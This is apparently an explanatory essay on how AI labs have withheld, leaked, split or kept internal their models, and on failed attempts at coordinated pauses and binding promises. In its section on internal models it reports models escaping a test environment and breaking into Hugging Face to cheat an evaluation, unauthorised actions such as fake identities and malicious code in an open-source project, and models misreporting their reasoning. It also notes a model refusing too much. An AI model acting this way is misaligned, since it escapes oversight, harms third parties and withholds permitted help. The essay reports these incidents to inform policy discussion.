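| LLaMA (Meta, February 2023) | The parameters, except from approved researchers | One week, because of a leak | Almost none |
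| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | All access, except for selected organisations | Probably four months or less at OpenAI, and perhaps a year for open-weight models | Finding and fixing flaws in software |

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), by an OpenAI team that included Dario and Daniela Amodei, warned that people could use such models to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI therefore published only a paper and a version with about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters.

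OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It released each version at about the point when withholding it no longer made a difference. Before the May release, for example, it judged that many groups could already train something similar.

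Other developers were surprisingly cooperative. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-sized copy. Hugging Face decided not to release the large model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest versions of Grover, their own model of the same type.

Then two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the two had no previous experience with language models. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google. On most test texts, their model predicted words about as well as GPT-2. One release was enough to undo the restraint of all the other groups, which was Yudkowsky's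 problem of the single defector.

The students also argued that withholding large language models would weaken the defence against machine-written text, because they thought these models were the best available tool for recognising it.

OpenAI spent the nine months studying the risks with outside partners. A Cornell team found that people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated that a practical system might need at least 99.9% accuracy, so the delay did not produce a reliable defence. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

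When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and other developers had already released larger models. In 2026, Altman called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". He also credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each one.

He is almost certainly right about GPT-2, since far stronger models have been public for years. His second point is more convenient for OpenAI, which earns money by releasing models. OpenAI's original worry also concerned later models. It wrote in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

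It took much longer for anyone to publish an equivalent of the next model, GPT-3. OpenAI kept the parameters and let customers use the model over the internet. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that DeepMind had produced a better model within seven months, but that 23 months passed before Meta published an equally good one. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, so training it was well beyond the means of two students with $50,000 of computing. The cost of training probably did more than secrecy to keep others from reproducing it.

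### LLaMA leaks within a week

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered researchers its four LLaMA models, which had between 7 and 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it trained them partly to help scientists who lacked the equipment to study larger systems. To "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", Meta used a non-commercial licence and decided on each request individually. Unlike GPT-3's customers, who could only send questions to OpenAI's computers, each researcher Meta approved received a complete copy of the model.

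On 3 March somebody posted Meta's LLaMA models on the message board 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* described this as the first public leak of a confidential model from a major technology company. Stability AI, a smaller company, had planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the model's parameters leaked in 2022, 12 days after the first stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

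Meta asked websites to take the files down, but by then people had copied them widely. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta's vetting appeared to have been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but Meta would still have had to trust every recipient and every computer on which a recipient stored the files.

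Two techniques helped hobbyists and university groups improve the models within days. One of them, quantisation, stores each parameter less precisely. The 13-billion-parameter model takes up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but 6.5 at 4 bits, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop. By 18 March a programmer had LLaMA running at a usable speed on a MacBook without a graphics processor.

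Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes it cheaper to retrain a model. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A developer can train two narrow tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original instead of adjusting every number in it. The two narrow tables hold 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original.

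On 13 March Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions, and a programmer used LoRA to do the same training within hours on one consumer graphics card. Vicuna followed on 19 March. Its developers trained it for $300 on conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared online. On 3 April a Berkeley group released Koala, which cost $100 to train. In more than half of comparisons with ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference.

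These prices cover only the final step. Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, and Vicuna's training also used ChatGPT's output. The leak let people with very little money improve a model they could not have afforded to train themselves.

### "We have no moat"

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a memo within the company about these developments. Fortune (2023) named him as its author. SemiAnalysis obtained the text from a public chat server and published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily overcome.

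Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting competitive advantage, because customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was of similar quality. He expected that small models, which many people could improve quickly, would overtake the giant models that only a few companies could train. He also thought secrecy was futile as long as researchers kept moving between companies and taking their knowledge with them.

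Sernau applied the same reasoning to safety. Google and OpenAI tried to control how people used their models, but he called this control "a fiction", because anyone with a forbidden purpose could download a different model. In his view, outsiders had made the problem of responsible release irrelevant without solving it.

Patel and Ahmad published the memo but disagreed with it. *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*, an article from The Verge, reports that Hassabis said he thought the memo was genuine but also rejected its conclusions. Commercial results so far support their view. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed ahead by spending far more on training, and they earn billions of dollars from their models. Some of Sernau's evidence was also weak. The claim that Vicuna equalled Google's Bard rested on GPT-4's ratings of the answers, a method Sernau himself called suspect.

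But Sernau's argument about control is right for any ability that open models already have. If Claude refuses a request, a person who can download an equally capable model loses almost nothing. Refusals and restricted access matter only while a lab's model can do something that open models cannot. Sernau thought Meta had gained the most from the leak because outsiders were improving its technology for free. Meta released its next model, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

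### The restricted models of 2026

Anthropic had a more concrete reason to withhold Claude Mythos Preview than OpenAI had with GPT-2. Without human help, the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. In its *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity.

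Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. An unofficial site, mythos.one, names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. It also lists more than 40 further organisations and $100 million in usage credits for the model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. He expected other models to have similar abilities before long.

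When Anthropic kept its chatbot private in 2022, outsiders had no opportunity to prepare, whereas Glasswing used the withheld model to address the danger it posed. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low and restricted the model voluntarily. This is to the company's credit, but it also means that its Responsible Scaling Policy would have allowed a general release.

On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic moved from withholding a whole model to withholding the most dangerous uses of its successor. It released the successor in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, passed high-risk questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners, dropped some of these safeguards.

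Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A government can therefore withhold a model that its developer wants to sell, and can hold several competitors to the same rule. But these measures applied to American companies, and the Chinese company Moonshot published its open-weight Kimi K3 that same July.

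OpenAI soon made a similar division independently. In August it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out a critical cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September it planned to release Astra widely but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

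A split release lets a company earn money from most of a model's abilities while it restricts the rest, so it can probably afford to keep the restrictions for longer. But the safeguards have to distinguish defenders from attackers, who may ask the same questions. Axios reported complaints that the first Fable refused too much, and Anthropic tried to correct this in an update. Outsiders can also look for ways around a public version's safeguards, or train their own models on its answers.

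The company must also decide whom to trust. By September, only American organisations could apply for the newer Mythos 5.1, through a programme for cybersecurity specialists or one for life scientists, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. A hospital in another country benefits when Glasswing partners fix a browser or operating system that it uses, but it cannot use Mythos to check software that it wrote itself.

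Anthropic's head start over other leading labs was short. Astra suggests that OpenAI had a model with comparable hacking abilities by August, though the two companies used different tests. Open-weight models are further behind, and scaling01 forecasts that Chinese models will not reach Mythos Preview's general level until March 2027.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model entirely in-house. In August 2026 Anthropic described an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used both models "heavily" for coding, long autonomous tasks, and generating data.

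All these uses can speed up the company's research. A model that writes code and runs experiments lets the same number of researchers test more ideas. The data it generates can also help train its successor, and competitors can't train their own models on its answers while it stays inside the company. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main software. Anthropic thought AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

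Withholding a model can therefore slow everyone except its developer. A careful developer may use its longer lead to work on safety, but its competitors can't be sure that it will, and they can see that it has a stronger model than any it sells. One analyst told Axios that if the other labs slowed down while Anthropic kept going internally, Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first. Fudenberg and Koh's result about companies that delay their releases points to the same problem.

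By November, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Axios reported the debate in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some of these people wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. They worried that models were learning to cheat on the tests used in their training and to give misleading accounts of their reasoning. IBTimes UK (2026) quoted Anthropic's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

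The events of that summer support Anthropic's reply. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models while testing their hacking skills. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Mythos 5. All of these incidents happened during testing, so a ban on public release would not have prevented them. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

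Anthropic had already begun to treat internal use as a risk in itself. In February, before giving its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview, the company checked whether the model might damage internal systems. This was its first such review, and it lasted 24 hours, which is short for a model that would then work on the company's own code. The August risk report also disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

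Withholding a model also means that fewer people can find its faults. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. Hassabis credits millions of users with finding faults. Without them, the company has to find the faults itself, and it may already be relying on the model for its work.

### Theft

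However a company restricts access, the model's parameters are still files that someone could steal. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid Meta's mistake when they let customers use a model over the internet without sending them the parameters, but hackers or disloyal employees could still take them. RAND concluded that no developer can currently keep out the most capable state hackers. This is especially worrying for a model withheld because it is dangerous, since the danger also makes it worth stealing.

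A developer can reduce this risk by improving its security before the model exists. Anthropic delayed training one recent model for this purpose, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The size of the best models also gives some protection. A hobbyist could run LLaMA on a laptop, but a thief would need many advanced chips to make much use of a frontier model. That makes governments and large companies the more likely thieves. They would have little reason to publish what they took, so the developer might go on believing that it still had months to prepare.

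### Time to patch

Mythos Preview is the best case for withholding a model because people can repair software. Once users have installed a repair, a model developed a year later can't exploit the flaw. The delay has lasting value if users install repairs before attackers have a model of similar ability.

After a model finds a flaw, the program's maintainers have to confirm it and write and test a repair, and then millions of users have to install the new version. Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities by April, but that count is a poor measure of how much safer people had become. A better measure would be the share of affected computers that had the repairs before comparable models spread. Each stronger model may also find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders will probably need a head start every time.

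Other dangers are harder to address in a few months. OpenAI's partners never found a reliable way to detect GPT-2's text, and more time might not have helped. To protect against AI that makes pathogens easier to create, Altman proposes countermeasures that would work on any pathogen, but society would have to develop and produce them before the ability spread. If the danger is that a model deceives its own developer, delaying its release helps only if researchers use the time to make the model safer. They have less time for that if the company is already using the model to build a more capable one.

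## Could the leading labs bind themselves and one another by promises?

A lab that withholds a dangerous model gains little time if its rivals carry on, so the leading labs have often promised to hold back together or to let one another go ahead. OpenAI made the boldest of these promises in 2018 and has never announced acting on it. The joint promises that followed deal mostly with testing and disclosure, and none limits how fast a company may advance. By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were asking governments to help impose limits that the companies had not managed to agree on among themselves.

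### The stop-and-assist clause

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger.

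Under its Charter, OpenAI would have to stop competing with a value-aligned rival that came close to success, and start assisting it, just when winning was worth most. But the Charter did not specify who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned or estimate its chance of success. It also gave no outsider the right to enforce the promise. "Assisting" could mean anything from lending a few researchers to handing over OpenAI's computers.

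In 2018 DeepMind was the project most likely to build AGI first, and two of OpenAI's founders had recently written that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. The OpenAI Charter's promise to assist a value-aligned project would have applied to DeepMind only if they judged Hassabis, whom they distrusted, to be value-aligned. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI thought policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough.

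The stop-and-assist commitment in OpenAI's Charter once had some legal backing. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company, which placed the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the commitment by default, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a group of legal advocates critical of the company's plans.

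In October 2025 OpenAI completed a different restructuring, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained 20 concessions, one of which requires the new company to publish the Charter and adopt it as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September 2026 that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, including the clause, but that the company had given little indication of how it regarded the obligation. The group asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report what it had done to prepare. It would be much harder for an attorney general to make OpenAI help a competitor than to check that it has published the Charter, and nobody has tested whether the agreements allow an attorney general to do so.

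The clause is missing from the five principles Altman set out in April 2026. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be open about changes to the company's principles, but did not say whether the new list replaced the old promise.

The next day OpenAI and Microsoft changed another arrangement that depended on AGI. Since 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology had been set to end once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces how the wording of that condition changed. In September Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. The companies' commercial contract therefore no longer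 gives anyone a reason to decide formally whether AGI has arrived.

Some people argued in 2026 that the clause's condition had been met. Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there". Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, was at or near the front of the field. If AGI was less than two years away and a safety-conscious rival might build it first, they argued, OpenAI should have been offering to help that rival.

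OpenAI could easily argue that the clause doesn't apply. It covers only a project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and OpenAI is unlikely to consider itself behind when its president thinks it has already reached AGI. OpenAI could also deny that Anthropic was safe enough to qualify. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. The clause makes most sense in a race with a clear leader, because when the lead changes every few weeks, each lab can expect to be ahead next month.

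### Four joint promises

The promises the labs made together asked less of them.

| Promise | Who made it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Researchers and executives, including Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk | Teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; nine more companies later | Eight commitments, including testing before release, protecting model parameters and sharing information about risks |
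| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Support for safety research and shared good practice |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including the four founders of the Forum, Meta, Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, and do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own thresholds |

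The Asilomar principle named no standards, so nobody could have caught a signatory breaking it. The Frontier Model Forum gave its members a place to exchange information about threats, but membership did not require any particular level of caution.

The White House commitments were specific enough to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best with 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they didn't disclose, so the study is better evidence about openness than about conduct. But a promise is not much use to rivals who can't see whether it is being kept.

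In Seoul, companies promised for the first time as a group to stop in some circumstances. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored only 52%. These are demanding standards for a young industry, and a company can behave well even if its framework scores badly.

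Critics also questioned whether Google had kept its word. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The frameworks themselves allow labs to loosen their commitments. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It said it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

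Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant companies used them. Whether Google adopts these safeguards may depend on whether other companies do, but Google set no procedure for deciding this.

The reasoning is fair for misuse that a competitor's model already makes possible. It is much weaker for the danger of losing control of a system, because each careless lab adds to that danger. And if every lab's safeguards depend on those of its rivals, one careless release can lower them all. Neither clause requires the company to do more when a competitor becomes more careful, although Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a limited commitment of that kind.

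In its framework, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that reached a "critical" level of ability until it had adequate safeguards, but it put off specifying those safeguards. When Astra approached that level in hacking in 2026, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August with new protections, before updating the framework to specify what such a model required.

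Not For Private Gain also points to a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union. This framework leaves out the commitment to stop further development at the critical level. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the framework, which is the weaker of its two sets of promises.

### Davos, January 2026

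At the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. Amodei said he too would prefer more time, but he doubted anyone could enforce an agreement with geopolitical rivals who were building the same technology at a similar pace. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out.

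The old hope was that a few leading labs would trust one another while export controls kept everyone else out. But export controls did not stop American companies such as OpenAI, Meta and xAI from buying all the chips they could afford.

### The calls for a slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a global mechanism to coordinate a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

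In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to have the option later. The request was modest and, like the 2023 statement on extinction, required little of the signatories. But this time they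 named the obstacle, "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and many of them worked for the companies applying that pressure.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the government's reply on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

Four days later Amodei published a longer plan. An hour after that, Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman and Hassabis both endorsed the plan's direction within nine hours of its publication (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

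Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Now researchers could learn a great deal, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger.

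The second step can't provide that much time. Amodei accepted a version of Bessent's objection. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, and that if they slow down more, "unpaced" Chinese projects will overtake them. That lead is probably less than a year, even on the longer forecasts. To get his extra year or two, Amodei would need a longer lead or China's agreement.

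The Anthropic co-founder's plan called for talks as well as restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger measures against distillation and theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. China had little reason to welcome an offer to slow down together while the United States tried to hold it back. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the two governments took the smaller step that month of agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

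### How would a lab know that its rivals had slowed?

Anthropic's June essay listed what a credible pause would need. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, verify that the others had stopped, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Quick detection matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that would both rather stop may race to disaster if each takes too long to notice what the other is doing.

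Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve part of this. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and evaluators could likewise check whether a lab trains and uses its models as it claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November with outside evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Embedded evaluators can't check a lab that doesn't admit them, and for now that includes the Chinese labs.

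It is also unclear what the evaluators should measure. Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next large training run, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller internal research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. A rival watching only the large run would overestimate how much Anthropic had slowed.

At the end of November, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that they proposed perplexity, along with other tests, as a common measure for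 comparing models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better.

An agreement would be easier to write if it limited a single number, such as perplexity. But two companies' perplexity figures are comparable only if they test on the same text in the same way. Perplexity can also miss abilities that a model gains later, when its developer trains it to reason or use tools, so a lab could respect a perplexity limit and still make its models considerably more dangerous.

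### When caution looks like a cartel

Even if the labs could check on one another, American law might forbid an agreement to pause. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. The classic example is a deal to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, a deal among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

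Even if a court weighed benefits against harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the premise that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market. Still, a company's lawyers would have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

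The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the problem is under control. The risk is high if the companies sign a contract with one another, but low if each decides for itself under public pressure, because then there is no agreement. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend than a joint contract. A plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause hold to prove that an agreement exists.

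OpenAI's Charter may have the same weakness. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it planned to work out the terms with the other project, and competition law is meant to prevent negotiated agreements to stop competing.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint cites the July statement as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but their lawyer says that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are no way to keep AI safe.

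The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because the chief executives endorsed a direction without settling on a pace. But the suit gives every lab's lawyers a reason to advise against anything more definite. Amodei had expected some such difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks among the labs "or at least enable" them. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, since companies obeying the same law are not conspiring.

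### Six signatures at the White House

On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with Brockman for OpenAI, signed another voluntary promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

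These measures could help outsiders detect a careless lab, but none of them limits how quickly a company may build more capable models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore pass a different test. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, and the accord does not cover Chinese developers.

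After a meeting in early December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month and aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Asking the state to do it

By then the leaders of the labs had been asking for something firmer for months. In July 2026 Hassabis published his plan for an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' watchdog. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, companies would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before entering the American market, including foreign and open-weight models. Most of the board would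 be independent of the industry, and the body could coordinate a slowdown in an emergency.

Amodei wanted a government agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. In an essay that the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* dates to June, he warned that the strongest systems might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aircraft. By November he had an outline for legislation, with mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and speed limits on the use of AI to build its own successors.

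Some critics think these proposals would favor the companies that made them too much. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect large companies with rules that small ones can't afford. In September he had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and both have since delayed some of their work. His point about cost still holds, because a large lab can spread the expense of audits over one family of models, while a business that adapts many small models cannot.

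Hassabis would avoid some of this by testing only frontier models and updating the definition of "frontier" as AI improves. But if the bar rises with the frontier, a model with last year's dangerous abilities may go untested, even if anyone can download it. Hassabis warned that within 18 months such models could carry serious biological and nuclear risks.

Others think the proposals are too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI was disappointed that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the standards body found a model dangerous. Tests before release also miss models that a company uses only internally. Amodei's November outline would narrow this gap by requiring assessments before training and internal use. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on Amodei's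 advice while his company was winning.

On 30 November Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all called again for limits or for governments to act. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, reports that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since the September essay. Congress and the White House bear much of the responsibility for this delay, but the labs' lobbying is also evidence of how much they want binding rules. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out in September that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Under the White House accord, OpenAI has now promised to hire an outside auditor voluntarily.

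## How did people in AI safety explain the failure, and what did they turn to?

People who once hoped for a single careful AI project, or a few, blame the failure of that hope on the economics of the technology, OpenAI's founders, the safety movement itself, or China. The timing of events gives some support to the first three explanations. China explains why the race is hard to stop much better than it explains how the race began. Since about 2022, many people in AI safety have turned to other strategies, most of which keep part of the old hope.

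### Was a single project ever realistic?

In a July 2026 interview printed in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, Mallaby calls Hassabis's early assumptions naive and says of the single-lab idea, "In retrospect, it's crazy." He attributes the idea to the state of the field in 2010, when AI could not recognise a photograph of a cat and everyone who believed in powerful AI could fit into one conference in San Francisco, so they felt like a single community. He thinks rivals were bound to appear once the technology began to work, because people are "tribal and disputatious and jealous". His interviewer, James Pethokoukis, thought the mistake was more basic, because anyone who expected AI to be so powerful should also have expected a mad race to develop and sell it.

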